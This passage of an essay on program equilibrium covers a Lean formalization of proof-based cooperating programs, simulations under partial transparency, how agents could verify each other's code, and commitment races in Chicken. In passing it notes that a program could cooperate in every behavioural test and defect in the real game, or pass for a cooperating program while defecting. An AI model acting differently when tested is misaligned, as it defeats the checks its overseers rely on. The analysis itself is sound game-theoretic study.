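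Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents, and took about two months. To rely on it, a reader needs to check only ten basic definitions. It covers 12 programs and settles the outcome for 69 of their 78 pairings, counting each program's match against itself.

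The other nine pairs depend on an open question about the length of proofs. In one, DupocBot plays DBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent would do against a program that always defects. DupocBot would defect against such a program, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But to prove this, DupocBot would have to prove, within k symbols, that one of its own searches through proofs of up to k symbols fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it does, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while DBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that such proofs are too long to find, and repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption.

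### Seeing only part of the program

Few agents could read everything about one another. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives probabilities for which program its opponent is, instead of the opponent's code. These probabilities can range from identifying the opponent exactly to being the same whoever the opponent is, in which case choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game. Gauthier's translucent agents fall between these extremes.

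Suppose that players have only partial information about each other's programs, and that each player can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player likes. If neither player randomizes, a theorem shows that the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. The partial information is therefore useless, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Tests of behaviour have this weakness if a program can tell the tests from the real game, because it can cooperate in every test and then defect.

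Duclaux and colleagues tested the model on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a library of eight programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
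| EBot | Defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect |

They first let the programs identify each other exactly and let players randomize their choice of program. The equilibria fall into three groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation is 1, 11/18 or 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program is needed in all of them. DupocBot makes defection less profitable, since DefectBot gets 3 points from CooperateBot but none from DupocBot. If a player randomizes only between CooperateBot and DupocBot, cooperation is stable only while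 the probability of CooperateBot is at most two-thirds. Above that, DefectBot would earn more than the 2 points that cooperators get.

A second test simulated 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mixture of programs. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and 959 did under the opposite assumption about the unsettled pairs. When Duclaux and colleagues added a program that defects only against DupocBot and another that defects only against one other particular opponent, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

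They then made the programs' information less exact, so that a program gave some probability to others that resembled its real opponent. Resemblance meant making the same moves against most opponents in one version and having similar code in the other. Transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that the information removes, from 0 to 1. A program's caution is the minimum probability it must give to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

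| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels of transparency, and none did below them. For example, with caution of 0.8 and resemblance in behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, and every population cooperated fully at 0.48. Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level, but no population at or above the threshold settled on it.

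The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about the unsettled pairs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency. The results also depend on the choice of programs. A player free to write any program might write one that passes for DupocBot and defects, but the library contains no program designed to do this. The low figures in the first rows therefore show how little information is enough among these eight programs, and may understate how much is needed against opponents who can disguise themselves.

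### What an agent would have to show

Cooperation between DupocBots depends on three conditions that the rules of the game guarantee: each program reads the code its opponent actually runs, nobody can change that code afterwards, and each player was free to choose any program. Outside the model, somebody has to make these conditions hold.

An agent cannot establish the first condition by sending its program's text, because it could send the text of DupocBot and run a program that defects, which would earn it 5 points against a real DupocBot. A long record of cooperation would not be enough either, since other programs could have produced the same record. The other player needs to inspect the machine on which the program runs, or both players need to hand their programs to a third party they trust to run them. In Tennenholtz's model, the rules of the game ensure that the programs the players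 submit are the ones that run.

Even an accurate copy of the code describes the agent only at the time of copying. If the agent can rewrite itself before it moves, it has the traveller's problem again, because once the other player has cooperated, it would gain by switching to a program that defects. A reader can check whether the code includes a routine for rewriting itself, but not whether the owner will replace the program. A third party could prevent replacement by holding the program from inspection until the move. Hardware that the owner cannot alter could also prevent it, if the other player can inspect the hardware.

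The third condition, free choice, is different because the opponent does not need to know whether it holds. DupocBot only has to prove what the other program will do, however that program came to be there. Free choice matters for predicting which programs the players will submit. If an agent is already running and cannot change its program, the theorems still establish how it will play against DupocBot, but the fact that no other program would have earned more does not help it decide what to do.

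Critch and colleagues suggest that organizations could meet similar conditions by inspecting each other's policies, culture and staff. They draft an "affidavit" in which two organizations record what they found and conclude that they will cooperate. The affidavit gives each organization the knowledge on which it is already disposed to act, but it enforces nothing. The comparison is weakest on the second condition, because people can depart from their organization's policies far more easily than a program can from its code.

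An agent that locks its code can no longer correct mistakes in it. Suppose that locking the code gains the agent 2 extra points if it has understood the game but loses it 40 if it has misunderstood. Locking is then worthwhile only if the probability of a misunderstanding is below 1 in 21. The agent can reduce the potential loss by locking in only the choice that others need to predict. For example, it could submit a small program for one game and remain free to revise everything else, including what it submits next time. This would not help if others needed to know how it will act in situations that nobody has yet described.

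### Commitment races

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that reads its opponent can protect its owner from exploitation. In Chicken, the same ability can invite it. Each driver can swerve or go straight, and each cell gives the row driver's payoff first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | −20, −20 |

In Chicken, the best response is to swerve if the other driver goes straight, and to go straight if the other swerves. Suppose one player submits a program that reads its opponent's code and always makes the best response. The other player can submit a program that always goes straight and get 4 points, while the first player gets 1. This is a program equilibrium, because the first player could only do worse by refusing to swerve.

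Each player would therefore like to commit to going straight before the other does. Suppose a player who commits gets 4 if the other learns of the commitment in time, but there is a probability p that the other has also committed without knowing of it. Committing is then worth 4(1 − p) − 20p, or 4 − 24p. If two uncommitted players both swerve, waiting is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. Committing is better if p is below 2/23, about 8.7%.

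If each player thinks the other has a 5% chance of committing, each expects 2.8 points from committing and 1.95 from waiting, so both commit and both get −20. Correct beliefs make this outcome less likely but still possible. If each player commits with probability 2/23, neither can do better by changing that probability, but both still commit in about one game in 132. They average about 1.91 points each, slightly less than the 2 they would get if neither could commit.

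*The Commitment Races problem* describes this as a general difficulty for agents that choose only by consequences. Such agents gain by threatening others, and they give in to commitments that others have already made. Whether an agent counts as committing first depends on how much it has learned about the others, not on when it commits. An agent that can work out another's commitment by thinking may therefore want to commit before it has thought. The post argues that this pushes agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise.

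Its main example has two agents, each committed to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands. Their formulas for a fair division differ slightly, so each considers the other's demand unfair, and they end up at war. A version of CliqueBot for Chicken would have the same problem. Two programs that swerve only for exact copies of themselves, and otherwise go straight, form a program equilibrium in which each player gets 2 points. But if one player adds a comment to its program, the two no longer match, so both go straight and crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same mismatch would have lowered each player's score by only 2 points.

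One objection is that capable agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. The post replies that they may have to choose before they are capable enough to foresee it. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. The post replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program may only need to change its code. The post's author once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution was not binding.

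This reply assumes that changing one's code is enough to make a commitment credible. Others have no reason to swerve unless they can verify the code and know that it will stay the same, so agents that cannot show both have less to gain by committing early. The post leaves open whether commitment races are a big problem, and it relies on reasoning and examples rather than measurements of how real agents behave.

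### Does updatelessness help?

An updateless agent does not give in just because it has learned of someone else's commitment, but *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that this only moves such races to the choice of policy. In Chicken, the agent still has to decide whether its move should depend on what it learns about the other driver. Others may exploit an agent that responds to what it learns, but an agent that doesn't respond may crash. The choice depends on the agent's initial probabilities. If two updateless agents both start out 95% sure that the other will respond to what it learns, both will plan to go straight whatever they learn.

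Yudkowsky objects in a comment that updateless agents need not avoid information, because they can learn anything and then react as their earlier selves would have wanted. Knowledge harms such an agent only if someone is specifically punishing it for knowing. The post's author agrees but thinks no rule tells every agent, whatever its initial beliefs, when to let its actions depend on what it learns. Agents with different beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash.

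This answer seems right. Yudkowsky's point shows that an updateless agent does not regret learning, by the standard of its initial beliefs, but two agents may still have started with incompatible beliefs. The author also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because the other side may be more intelligent too, just as getting better at Go does not make it easier to beat a copy of yourself.

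Another commenter proposes that agents should be updateless about what they observe but update on the results of their own calculations, so that they never have a reason to commit before thinking. The commenter accepts that such agents would do badly in some cases, such as a bet on a distant digit of π that they have already calculated. The author replies that the line between observation and calculation may not be sharp, and that other agents might not follow the rule. If one driver thinks the problem through and the other commits before thinking, the first may conclude that it should swerve.

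A driver could discourage opponents from committing early by sometimes refusing to swerve for those that do. If it goes straight 10% of the time against a committed opponent, that opponent averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 points, less than the 2 points it would get if both swerved. The driver averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, compared with 1 if it always swerved. The policy helps only if opponents read it before they commit, and otherwise just adds a risk of crashing.
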